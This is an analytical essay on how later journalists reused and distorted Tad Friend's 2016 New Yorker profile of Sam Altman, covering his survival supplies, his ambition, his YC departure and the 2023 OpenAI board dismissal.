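# How Tad Friend's 2016 profile of Sam Altman was reread after ChatGPT and the OpenAI board crisis

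## The 2016 profile and its first readers

In October 2016 *The New Yorker* published a long profile of Sam Altman by its staff writer Tad Friend. Altman was 31 and ran Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley programme that funds and trains new companies in return for a share in them. He was also co-chairman of OpenAI, a small nonprofit laboratory for artificial intelligence. Six years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Altman became famous. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed him, and within five days the company agreed to take him back.

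After each of those events, journalists returned to Friend's article to quote its passages about the supplies Altman kept in case of catastrophe, how badly he wanted to win, and a plan for an elected board to govern OpenAI. Whether the article was an early warning, as it can now seem, depends on what people said in 2016, who said it, and what it could have meant to readers who did not know what would happen next.

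### The writer, his subject and a very small OpenAI

Friend has been on the magazine's staff since 1998 and writes its "Letter from California". A biographical note from Dartmouth lists his profiles of Altman, Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, and The Politic's *Interview with Tad Friend, Staff Writer for The New Yorker* adds the actors Donald Glover, Anna Faris and Ben Stiller. He has written about AI, but much of his work is profiles, which helps explain why his piece on a technology investor includes so much about cars, headaches and what Altman's mother thinks.

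Altman co-founded Loopt, a start-up that joined YC's first intake in the summer of 2005 and that the payments company Green Dot bought in 2012. In 2014 YC's co-founder Paul Graham chose him as his successor. Graham (2014), in *Sam Altman for President*, explained that YC had to grow and that he himself was the wrong person to grow it. He described Altman as "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent". Altman expanded YC, and his title changed to reflect its growth. Altman (2016), in *YC Changes*, announced in September that he would be president of "YC Group", which included the original programme, an investment fund for more mature companies, a research arm and a planned online course.

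Altman mentioned OpenAI once in that announcement, listing it among four groups that YC's research arm supported, alongside projects on basic income and on cities and a group called HARC. The laboratory was ten months old when the profile appeared. OpenAI (2015) had introduced itself the previous December as a nonprofit that would try to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to make money. Altman and Musk were its co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever directed the research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. OpenAI named no chief executive at its launch, and Altman had another job, so saying that he "ran" OpenAI in 2016 slightly overstates his role.

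OpenAI's spending was modest too. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but the founders expected to use only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. According to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, OpenAI spent about $11 million in its first year, most of it on pay and benefits, and employed 52 people in 2016. Some of the early money came from Altman himself. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* mentions a $10 million loan from him among the assets in OpenAI's 2016 application for charitable status.

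### A profile of Y Combinator, mostly

Friend's piece filled 13 pages of the 10 October issue. It was titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online. The online title borrows the nineteenth-century phrase for the belief that the United States was bound to spread across North America. The online version was out by 3 October, when the first news items about it appeared.

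Both titles suit a story about YC's expansion. One of the fuller summaries from that month is *The guy refounding one of the world’s greatest accelerators* (2016), two paragraphs in the Egyptian business newsletter Enterprise. It reports that eleven YC graduates were worth at least a billion dollars each, while almost half of the North American accelerators (programmes like YC) in a 2012 study had never produced a company that went on to raise venture capital. It also covers the sale of Loopt for $43 million, at a loss to its investors, and Altman's plan to "refound" YC and expand it from a few hundred companies a year to a thousand and then ten thousand. The summary quotes Graham as saying of Altman that "his goal is to make the whole future", but it does not mention OpenAI.

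One summary proves little, especially from a business newsletter, but most of the early coverage has the same gap. Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, explained to *Fortune* readers what YC was and how its "batches" of companies worked. He mentioned Altman's fears about AI but not OpenAI. The *Independent* and Business Insider both introduced Altman as the man who runs Y Combinator. Among these early readers, only the San Francisco news site SFist named OpenAI, the organisation that later made people want to reread the profile.

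The controversy around Altman that month had nothing to do with AI either. Lashinsky's essay first ran in *Data Sheet*, *Fortune*'s technology newsletter, and in the same edition Hackett (2016) summarised a quarrel over Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and part-time partner at YC who had just given $1.25 million to support Donald Trump's campaign. Altman opposed Trump but stood by Thiel, and two prominent women in the industry, Ellen Pao and Tracy Chou, cut ties with YC over it.

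### Delight, mockery and two news items

Lashinsky took about two weeks to finish the article, which he called "a delightful read". He also found it "maddening" that anyone should spend so many words on "a 31-year-old, socially awkward futurist". That was a reasonable complaint in 2016, when Altman had built one company with middling results, had led YC for two and a half years, and co-chaired a laboratory with about fifty staff. But Lashinsky described Altman more sharply than the complaint suggests, as a master networker and "empire builder" who could propose, "without a trace of irony", a stipend for every human being once robots did all the work. Altman's ambition was already plain to a business reader. Lashinsky found it fascinating and a bit tedious, and gave no sign that he thought it dangerous.

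SFist was ruder, and opened by announcing that Altman could see the future and that, beyond the profits, he saw an AI apocalypse. It called him "a slightly stilted savant" and OpenAI's mission "vague", and suggested that Altman and Musk were paying themselves a backhanded compliment by imagining their power and responsibility as so vast.

The word "vague" was fair enough. OpenAI's founding statement had a goal (AI that benefits everyone) and some working habits, such as publishing research and sharing patents, but nothing by which an outsider could tell whether the laboratory was succeeding. The joke about self-importance is less convincing now. It depended on readers agreeing that these two men could not matter much to the future of AI, and after ChatGPT few people would agree. Altman's estimate of his own influence was less silly than it looked to SFist, though that does not make his fears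 of catastrophe correct.

Business Insider turned parts of the profile into news items. Its Indian edition ran two on 3 October, less than three hours apart. *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help* (2016) picked up a passing remark in the profile about people who suspect that the world is a computer simulation. *Paranoid people in Silicon Valley have three popular theories* (2016) used Altman's comments on how the world might end, whether through an engineered virus, hostile AI, or nuclear war over scarce resources. For the second item, the site also wrote to Altman, who made light of his own preparations in an emailed reply. The item is useful because it preserves what he said about the passage on the day it became news.

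The simulation remark spread further that week than anything else in the profile. Friend had written, in his own voice, that many people in Silicon Valley were obsessed with the simulation hypothesis, and that two technology billionaires had secretly engaged scientists to work on breaking us out of the simulation. Griffin (2016) quoted the sentences correctly in the *Independent* article *Tech billionaires convinced we live in the Matrix are secretly funding scientists*, credited them to Friend, and pointed out that Friend had not said whether Altman was one of the two. Brown, in the Digital Trends article *‘The Matrix’ revisited*, misattributed the same words to Altman, printing them as something he "told The New Yorker".

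It was a small slip that did nobody's reputation any harm. Enterprise made a smaller one when it credited a remark about YC's growing ambition to the "venture capitalist Andreessen Horowitz", which is a firm. Both errors appeared soon after publication, when the full article was easy to find and nobody had much reason to distort it. A magazine profile mixes its subject's words with those of his friends, his mother, his colleagues and the writer, so a sentence quoted on its own is easily attributed to the wrong person. Anyone who reads a line from the 2016 profile in a 2023 article first needs to check who said it.

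### What happened next

The later readings make sense only against a handful of dates.

- **8 March 2019.** YC announced that Altman was stepping down as president. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters that he would spend more time on AI and stay on as YC's chairman. By 20 May, when Altman (2019) named Geoff Ralston as the new president, he described his own remaining role as that of an adviser.
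- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT. HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, cite Altman's figure of a million users within five days and an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS of 100 million a month by January 2023.
- **17 November 2023.** The nonprofit board, meaning the directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI, dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) published the decision the same day, with a sentence about his lack of candour towards the directors.
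- **21 November 2023.** Late that evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for his return under a new board. Michigan Public's *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive* (2023) dates the announcement to late Tuesday, the 21st. Fortune (2023) has early Wednesday, which is why some accounts give the 22nd. Time zones probably account for the difference.

The profile appeared just over seven years before Altman's dismissal. For the first six of those years, people outside the industry had little reason to look it up.

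### What a later writer can do with an old quotation

An old remark can serve as biographical detail. In a scene from the profile that SFist quoted, Altman tells a group that he owns five cars, two of them McLarens. Business Insider highlighted the profile's report that he once worked so hard he got scurvy. A writer who repeats such details in 2023 should report them accurately and give their date. The usual mistake is to write that Altman owns five cars, rather than that he owned them in 2016. Such details support few conclusions, but that is not a problem if the writer bases no argument on them.

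Other writers compare the old quotations with what the person says now. Griffin also quoted a passage in which Altman said that people and machines had already begun to merge and that "a merge is our best scenario", because he thought one side would otherwise enslave the other. If a journalist printed that next to a soothing speech by Altman about AI as a helpful tool, the pairing would suggest that he either had changed his mind or was hiding what he believed. The two quotations alone could not show which. People do change their minds in seven years, especially about a technology that has changed as much as this one. The comparison is useful only if both remarks concern the same question and the reader sees enough of each to tell that they do.

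The most ambitious use treats the remark as evidence of a lasting trait, visible in 2016, that helps explain an event years later. This is the hardest of these claims to support, because thirteen pages of anecdote contain a sentence to fit almost any outcome. In 2014, for example, Graham described Altman in one sentence as both "fearsomely effective" and "fundamentally benevolent". A journalist could quote the first phrase to explain why Altman won his job back, or the second to explain why hundreds of employees demanded his return.

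A quotation is better evidence of Altman's character when the speaker knew him well, when other people independently said much the same, and when the writer has looked for remarks that point the other way. Jokes are weaker evidence, as are quotations that appeal mainly because they sound good in hindsight.

### When a 2016 statement counts as prescient

Friend himself used the word "prescience" to describe the short, confident advice that Altman gave to young founders, in a loose sense close to "shrewdness". A stricter definition is more useful for judging whether the profile contained any foresight. Under that definition, a statement from 2016 is prescient if it was specific enough that it could have proved wrong and later events bore it out.

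Suppose one of Altman's colleagues had told Friend, "Within ten years Sam will leave YC to work on OpenAI, and OpenAI's own board will fire him." This would pass as a prediction because it could have been wrong. Altman might have stayed at YC, OpenAI might have folded, or its directors might have backed him throughout. It would also have come true, as Altman left YC in 2019 and the board dismissed him in 2023. His return five days later would not make the prediction wrong, because the colleague said nothing about how long the dismissal would last.

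If the colleague had said "Wherever Sam goes, there will be drama," the remark would have failed as a prediction, however good a headline it made after November 2023, because it set no deadline and didn't specify how much drama would count. Even if Altman had spent those years quietly running YC, an admirer of the remark could have pointed to the row over Thiel or asked for more time.

Altman's blog post *Technology predictions* lists confident statements that turned out badly. One, which he credits to "many otherwise smart people" in late 2013, was that Bitcoin would trade at $10,000 or more and be in wide use by the end of 2014. The forecast was wrong, but anyone could check it because it included a price and a deadline.

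## The survival supplies passage after ChatGPT

The passage about survival supplies began with Altman telling some start-up founders about his hobbies by a fire pit at a YC party. After mentioning his five cars and the planes he rented, he added an "odd one", preparing for survival. The founders looked bewildered, so he explained that when his friends got drunk, they talked about the ways the world would end.

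In the version that SFist quoted in October 2016, Altman's first disaster scenario was a virus. About five years earlier, a Dutch laboratory had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus to make it highly contagious. Altman said that after this, the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus in the next twenty years became "nonzero". He covered the other two popular scenarios, "A.I. that attacks us" and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources, in a single sentence.

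Altman then said he had guns, gold, batteries, water, antibiotics, potassium iodide, gas masks from the Israeli military, and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". Big Sur is a thinly populated stretch of the Californian coast. Friend added that Altman's backup plan, "if the pandemic does come", was to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

The only danger Altman explained at any length was a disease, and the New Zealand plan was for a disease too. None of the supplies on his list is a defence against AI in particular. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, so it is a precaution against nuclear war or a reactor accident. Guns, gold and water might help in almost any breakdown of order.

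When Business Insider emailed him about it, Altman played it down. He replied that most of his friends did not think the world was actually going to end. They thought that technology made the world more volatile and that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for" (a tail risk is an unlikely event with very bad consequences). He was describing his friends' beliefs, not giving his own estimate. As for his own reasons, he wrote that he loved Big Sur anyway, that the supplies appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and that he collected them for fun and never expected to use them.

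As the head of an investment programme, Altman had good reason to sound relaxed about the apocalypse when a news site wrote to him, so we can't tell from his email how worried he really was. It is still his own explanation, from the week the profile came out. The same Business Insider item also contains the first small change to the passage. Altman had mentioned AI that attacks us but not sentience, and the site changed this to AI that would "become sentient" and attack.

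### The passage returns in 2023

Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's CEO Once Bragged About His Hoard of Guns and Gas Masks* brought the story back in early 2023, in the third month of excitement over ChatGPT. Writing for the technology site Futurism, she compared Altman to the doomsday prepper in a recent episode of the television drama *The Last of Us*. She kept the virus first and AI second but told readers that he had given two scenarios, leaving out nuclear war. "Bragged" is also too strong for something he introduced as odd, and the caption under his photograph uses "admitted" instead.

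Al-Sibai also mistakenly described Altman as the current president of Y Combinator, a job he had left almost four years earlier. This mistake matters more for later readers of the profile because it shows that they could take other old details, including the guns, as current.

Her article mentioned the gas masks alongside the fact that a company that had started out promising responsible AI was now making a lot of money, but she drew no conclusion. That spring, after technology experts called for a pause in training the most powerful models, *Sam Altman*, a profile in the Irish newspaper Business Post, used "optimistic survivalist" in its headline.

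At the end of May, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had named roughly the same three dangers at the fire pit, but the statement put AI first. Futurism found "more than a hint of irony" in his signature because he was building the technology he was warning about, and reminded readers that he was a doomsday prepper.

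Altman's prepping doesn't add to the irony. Futurism's article ended by suggesting that he was looking after his financial interests, and that sounding worried was good for OpenAI's profile. His 2016 remarks are, if anything, evidence against this, because he listed hostile AI among the popular ways for the world to end six years before he had a famous AI product to promote. A reader could still think his fear was marketing, but it is hard to support that view with the supplies, which fit better with sincere fear.

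In the same week, the English-lesson site Deep English published *CEO of AI Giant is Prepping for AI Attack*. Only the headline narrows Altman's fears to AI, as the lesson also names nuclear war and pandemics. A 2023 Business Insider article attributed the same supplies to fears of a synthetic virus or nuclear war and left out AI, although it also quoted Altman as worrying about AI "a lot". Analytics India Magazine mentioned the virus and AI but left out nuclear war. It also described the supplies as "hidden away", although Altman had told people at a party about them.

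### A house, some "structures" and no bunker

*Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a long New York Magazine profile published in September 2023 with its own interviews, says that Altman "bought a prepper house in Big Sur and stocked it with guns and gold". The 2016 passage mentions land there but no house.

The magazine names no source for the house, so the detail could be a loose retelling of Friend's profile or new reporting. The writer had interviewed Altman at OpenAI's office in August and had spoken to a friend of his and to members of his family. She also reported that early in the pandemic he wore his Israeli gas mask, one of the things he had never expected to use. She can't have got that from an article published in 2016.

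Altman returned to the subject a few weeks later. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) places him at the *Wall Street Journal*'s technology conference in Laguna Beach on 17 October, a month before his dismissal. The *Journal*'s Joanna Stern asked whether developments in AI worried him so much that he had a bunker. Business Insider reported his answer: "I have like structures, but I wouldn't say a bunker." He did not explain what the structures were. His answer is consistent with a house in Big Sur, but the structures could be elsewhere.

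He then called the question ridiculous, because "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some scepticism about his answer is fair, since an AI executive would not want to seem to be planning an escape from his own product. But the answer is consistent with the 2016 list, which contains nothing that would obviously stop a hostile AI. After October 2023, anyone who wrote that the supplies were for an AI takeover was contradicting Altman's most recent public remark about them.

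### The week of the dismissal

*Fortune* took up the passage on the afternoon of 21 November, while Altman was still out of his job. Hagy (2023), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*, introduced him as "a college dropout and doomsday prepper from Missouri who likes fast cars". She was careful to write that he owned the cars "by 2016", but less careful with his friends' scenarios for the end of the world. She paraphrased these as man-made viruses and "AI uprisings that throw nations into fights over scarce resources".

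Altman had described two separate dangers there, but in Hagy's version the AI causes the war, and she leaves out the nuclear weapons. She probably just condensed the sentence too much, but the change makes AI a much bigger part of the passage. Her next paragraph begins with fear of AI as part of the reason Altman founded OpenAI, so the stockpile reads like the start of the company's history. Neither she nor Al-Sibai mentioned that Altman had told Business Insider he stockpiled for fun.

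Later that month, the journalist and lawyer Jill Filipovic complained in *You Should Be Terrified of What's Happening With AI* that news outlets had covered the dismissal as a power struggle out of the television series *Succession* rather than as a battle over the future of humanity. She argued that even optimists who work in AI generally accept that the worst case is human extinction. Her example was Altman, who had "a full prepper setup prepared in case the robots take over". She added that Altman himself said none of it would help if AI became too powerful.

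That last part is probably the October remark to Stern. If so, Filipovic combined a list from 2016 with a comment from 2023 and put both in the present tense. They don't fit together well, because it is strange to say Altman keeps guns and gas masks in case of a powerful AI if he thinks they are useless against one. Her claim about optimists could well be true anyway. Altman's signature on the May statement supports it much better than his gas masks do, since the statement was recent, public and about AI.

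The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks*, whose full headline ends "In Case AI Takes Over", appeared just after Altman's reinstatement. The article borrows Filipovic's description of him as a "young genius who checks all the Silicon Valley boxes", including prepping, and argues that he was already that person in 2016. It later quotes the passage at length, including all three scenarios with the virus first, so readers who got that far could see that the headline was wrong.

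The text in between probably explains the headline. The Deep Dive retold a Reuters report that, before the dismissal, some OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter. OpenAI had barely begun when Altman listed his supplies, but after four paragraphs on the letter and the dismissal, his guns and gas masks look like preparations for something he knew the company had developed. The old profile also "revealed" very little in 2023, since Business Insider had reported the same supplies the week the profile was published.

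### Did Silicon Valley see Covid-19 coming?

The Deep Dive interrupted the quotation to say that "The Silicon Valley bros saw Covid-19 coming", along with the world fighting over resources. This is the only claim in these articles that the passage predicted something, and it is unjustified.

In the 2016 profile, Altman gave a lethal synthetic virus a "nonzero" chance of being released within twenty years. If none is released by 2036, he will not have been wrong, because even a one in a million chance is nonzero. Despite its deadline, the statement fails the test for prescience because no outcome could refute it.

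Altman was also describing a different event from the Covid-19 pandemic. He was talking about an engineered virus, and his example was a bird flu. Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus, and whether a laboratory was involved in its origin is still disputed. Even a proven laboratory leak would not show that the virus was synthetic. Altman's scenario of fighting over resources was a nuclear war, which has not happened.

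Altman deserves some credit for taking pandemic preparation seriously when SFist found his whole escape plan funny. Someone who kept masks and antibiotics in 2016 had fewer supplies to buy in 2020. That was a sensible precaution, but crediting him with foresight about Covid-19 would mean giving the same credit to everyone who ever worried about a pandemic.

### Later versions

Later versions of the wording were not always worse. In December 2024, InsideHook's *The Billionaires and Their Doomsday Bunkers* kept all three dangers, as "ruthless viruses, nukes or rogue AI". Two months earlier, Carrigan (2024), in *Sam Altman*, had quoted a book on Altman which reports that he spent "a great deal of time and money" on his preparations and that death seemed to terrify him. This makes the preparations sound much more serious than little boy fantasies. Both accounts could be true, since people spend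 plenty of time and money on hobbies, but a writer who has only the book's version will picture a much more frightened man.

Accounts of the New Zealand plan also changed. In a May 2025 version from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Thiel tells Altman about his own plan to escape there by private jet after a natural disaster or a political breakdown. RTÉ may have used another source, but in the 2016 profile the backup plan was Altman's and the trigger was a pandemic.

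Cooperman (2025), in *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, combined Friend's list with the house described in *New York* magazine. If Altman really believes that enough knowledge can solve any problem, she asked, why "is he stockpiling" these supplies in his prepper house? The rhetorical question is a good one, but the list was nine years old by then. Someone can also believe a problem is solvable and still keep some water and batteries in case it isn't solved in time.

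In October 2025, Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* that Altman had his guns, gold and properties for "AI-inflicted armageddon". Her evidence was the 2016 quotation, although Futurism had used it in 2023 to present Altman as afraid of a laboratory virus first and AI second. A better example in her article, taken from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, is explicitly about AI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI."

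The passage was still being cited ten years after publication. The Chinese business site Huxiu opens its 2026 article *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* ("Building AI while digging bunkers, what are Silicon Valley's elites afraid of?") with Altman's guns, gold and gas masks. It then cites a Reuters report from 4 October 2026 in which he argued that society must tolerate some bad things, such as hacking, scams and misuse, to get the benefits of AI and leave people free to use it. Huxiu accuses him of hypocrisy for asking the public to accept the risk while quietly preparing his own escape.

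But the two remarks are about different risks. In 2016 Altman was talking about engineered viruses, AI that attacks us and nuclear war, all far worse than the hacking and online scams he now asks people to put up with. Land in Big Sur wouldn't protect him from those scams. "Quietly" is also wrong, because he talked about his preparations at a party, to a magazine and to a news site. Huxiu's complaint about who carries the risk is stronger when it isn't about Altman. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Huxiu reports that some early employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, are thinking of buying remote land so that they can leave quickly if AI goes wrong.

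## The passages on Altman's drive to win, after his dismissal

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI announced that a review by the directors had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. The directors gave no examples. According to *TIME*'s 2023 CEO of the Year profile, they said the dispute was about Altman's behaviour and his "lack of transparency" towards them, not the safety of OpenAI's products, the way it sold its technology or the pace of its research.

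Journalists now had a serious charge but no examples to illustrate it, so they searched Altman's past for some. Some interviewed his former colleagues, while others used old quotations about his ambition, which were much easier to find. But a chief executive can want very badly to win and still be candid with his directors about how he plans to do it.

### What the directors said later

Six months after the dismissal, Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and one of the four directors who had voted for it, gave a fuller explanation. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she told a podcast Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases resorted to "outright lying to the board". The directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. She said that when she co-wrote a paper more favorable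 to Anthropic's safety approach than to OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She also denied that a technological advance had frightened the board into acting, the theory that had made Altman's gas masks look sinister in the month of his dismissal.

The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI didn't expect the chatbot to be a big deal, and developers had been able to use the model behind it for months. The story about the paper is much more serious, but in 2024 the evidence for it was Toner's account and anonymous sources. Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new directors hired to look into the affair, had concluded in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is not a finding that he had told the truth.

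*TIME* had already collected similar complaints. It interviewed more than 20 people in Altman's circle, and four who had worked with him said he could be slippery and at times deceptive. Two people familiar with the board's proceedings said he had repeatedly received feedback that he was sometimes dishonest to make people feel he agreed with them. One of them called him a really nice guy who cared about humanity, but also saw a clear pattern of "really seeking power in an extreme way".

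The best argument for connecting the old stories about ambition with the dismissal is that the two sources thought Altman's dishonesty was part of how he gained power. If they were right, a 2016 remark about his need to be in charge is at least relevant. But the link between ambition and dishonesty comes from people who followed the board in 2023, not from the profile. A writer who quotes only the remarks about ambition leaves readers to assume the dishonesty, which is the part that needs evidence.

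### How Altman left Y Combinator

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, *The Washington Post* reported that he had been dismissed from a job before. Gulf News reprinted the article as *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. It cites three people familiar with the incident, who said that Paul Graham, who had chosen Altman to run YC, flew from Britain to San Francisco in 2019 to remove him because he worried that Altman put his own interests ahead of YC's.

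The *Post*'s sources complained that Altman was often absent and neglected some of the start-ups he was supposed to help. OpenAI was the largest of his competing priorities. Another concern was that he invested in YC companies through a fund he had created with his brother Jack, although other founders did the same and YC only later limited the practice.

Al-Sibai quickly found a precedent for the blow-up at OpenAI, asking "Why does this keep happening?" in Futurism's *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*. The two cases were alike in that a close colleague told Altman to go, but people at YC objected that he was busy elsewhere, while OpenAI's directors objected that they couldn't believe him.

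Graham disputed the story. In December 2023 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that if anyone had "fired" Altman, it was Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and YC co-founder. He added that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman "agreed immediately". When Toner repeated the claim in May 2024, Graham said that he and Livingston had asked Altman to choose between YC and OpenAI.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graham could have crossed the Atlantic to present that choice, and an employee who is told to choose between two employers and picks the other one still loses his job. But Altman could apparently have kept the job by choosing differently, and people who are being fired don't usually have that option. *The New Yorker* retold the story in April 2026, and Graham objected again. In *OpenAI #16*, a long commentary on the magazine's article, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Graham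 had misdescribed the article rather than contradicted it.

In either version, Altman left because OpenAI was taking up his time. Readers in 2016 could have predicted that problem, since he was openly running one organisation and co-chairing another, but it gave them no basis for inferring that he would mislead a board.

A story about Loopt, Altman's first company, would be better evidence. Toner also said that its managers had twice asked the board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The requests had first become public in December 2023, more than ten years after the events, when the *Journal* reported them from unnamed sources. If the story is true, former colleagues could have told Friend in 2016 about the trait that OpenAI's directors later complained of.

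### The king of the cannibals

Hagy had chosen a more flattering quotation for *Fortune* on 21 November, hours before OpenAI announced Altman's return. Her headline uses Graham's remark that if you parachuted Altman onto an island full of cannibals and came back five years later, "he'd be the king". The headline also mentions a "dramatic return", but in the article Altman is on his way to Microsoft and his return is only rumoured, so *Fortune* may have changed the headline later.

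Graham made the remark in a 2008 essay on raising money, when Altman was 23 and running Loopt. He meant that Altman would succeed with or without investors. The remark has nothing to do with Friend's profile. Hagy gives the year and keeps the remark separate from the cars and gas masks, which she credits to *The New Yorker*. She ends with a line Graham wrote in 2009, about people with "such force of will that they're going to get whatever they want".

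Graham was Altman's mentor and had a stake in being right about him. In 2008 he was praising the founder of a company YC had invested in, in an essay for other founders. By 2014 he was explaining why he had picked Altman to succeed him. His comments and the 2016 profile are not independent evidence of Altman's ambition, especially since Friend quoted Graham.

In 2008, Paul Graham said you could parachute Altman onto an island full of cannibals, come back in five years, and find him king. Five years later, Loopt was gone and Altman wasn't yet running YC, so the remark seemed a poor forecast. It seemed a better one in 2023, when Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after his dismissal. But Graham's five years were part of a joke, and nobody could have said in 2008 what would have proved it wrong.

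People also disagree about whether the remark is a compliment. Hagy took it as a sign of even greater success to come. *TIME* used it the next month to show the strategic talent, ambition and tenacity that Graham had seen in the young Altman. Someone who distrusts Altman could quote the same words as a warning that he ends up ruling wherever he lands. All three readings assume that he is good at getting power, and the remark doesn't show whether he is honest about it.

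### "I have to win, and I'm in charge of everything"

Jack Altman summed up his older brother's attitude as "I have to win, and I'm in charge of everything," which sounds much more like an explanation of the dismissal. Cooperman quoted the line in September 2025 in *The Common Reader*, a magazine at Washington University in St. Louis, after describing a family in "restless, unceasing competition" over games, puzzles, sports and school.

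The line apparently goes back to the 2016 profile, but Cooperman gives no source, year or occasion for it. Elsewhere in the essay she credits one quotation to Altman's "New Yorker profiler" and another to New York Magazine, whose September 2023 profile she had evidently read. Without a date, a reader in 2025 can't tell whether Jack was chatting about childhood games when his brother was a little-known investor or commenting on a man who had just beaten his own board. If he said it in 2016, the dismissal can't have influenced him, so the line is better evidence of an old trait. He is also less likely to have been talking about anything as serious as corporate control.

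The quotation is also easy to misattribute, because the "I" is Sam but the speaker is Jack. Anyone who takes the words out of Cooperman's sentence could present a younger brother's impression as a confession by the chief executive of OpenAI. Digital Trends made a similar but harmless mistake with the simulation remark, whereas this one would look like proof of motive.

Jack is a good witness in some ways. He knew his brother for longer than any director did, and he has no obvious reason to make him look bad. But younger brothers tend to remember being bossed about and to exaggerate for a laugh. His line reads like family teasing next to Cooperman's following anecdote, in which their mother settled the contest for her affection by printing a "Mom's Favorite" T-shirt for each of her four children.

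Cooperman uses it to raise a larger question, "just how power-hungry is Altman". Her better evidence is a story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Altman told an audience that the best book he had read the previous year was *The Mind of Napoleon*. He called Napoleon deeply flawed but impressive, and admired his understanding of how to build a system in which "you can kind of control the people". These are at least Altman's own words about power, spoken as an adult. But he was only talking about a book, and an interest in Napoleon is not rare among ambitious men.

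Cooperman also quotes Friend's own 2016 judgment that Altman's weakness was an "utter lack of interest in ineffective people", a group that Friend thought included most of us. She takes this to hint that Altman prefers artificial intelligence to human beings, which reads too much into a remark about impatience. The remark is a real criticism of Altman's character, printed years before he was famous, but it concerns whom he pays attention to, not whether he tells them the truth.

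The 2016 material supports the claim that people close to Altman already found him extremely driven. Graham's remark to Friend about making the whole future is evidence of this, and so is Jack's line, if it is as old as it seems. Neither remark gave reason to expect his dismissal. Altman's drive would have explained his success equally well if the board had kept him, and it does explain why he fought so hard to return. The board complained about a lack of candour, and none of the passages that Hagy, Cooperman and the other later writers took from the profile is about candour.

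### The 2026 investigation

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* did raise it, in an article of about 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They had spoken to Altman many times and to more than a hundred people with close connections to him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the article's main new evidence, memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic.

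Sutskever had put together about seventy pages of internal messages for the board. In the memos, the reporters found a long list of smaller things, such as Altman allegedly offering the same job to two people, but no single piece of evidence that settled the matter. In one of the more serious episodes, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei discovered that a deal with Microsoft contained a clause letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He thought this betrayed a central safety promise. Altman denied the clause was there, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the reporters he didn't remember this.

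The investigation also comes closest to connecting Altman's competitiveness as a boy with the distrust he faced as an executive. Most of the people interviewed agreed that Altman had "a relentless will to power". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview with both reporters, Farrow says that Altman apparently told colleagues he had been a champion table tennis player, and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says he was probably joking.

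The table tennis story is trivial, but it shows what is missing from Jack's. Someone who had to win would practise, sulk or refuse to play. Altman's colleagues remembered the game because he had told them something untrue that playing would soon disprove. Farrow's point was that people couldn't rely on what Altman said even when he had nothing to gain by misleading them. If that is right, the need to win doesn't explain his behaviour very well.

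Farrow gave WNYC Studios another explanation, that Altman works out what the person across the table wants and then says he wants it too. Altman himself told the reporters that he had had some problems of this kind, and spoke of deep roots in being a people pleaser. Farrow found this more convincing than the view of the harshest critics, who call Altman Machiavellian. It also fits the feedback that *TIME* had described in 2023, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2016 quotations, in which Altman has to be in charge and is bored by most people. Perhaps he only bothers to please people who are useful to him. One former board member did describe him as both eager to be liked and almost indifferent to the consequences of deceiving someone.

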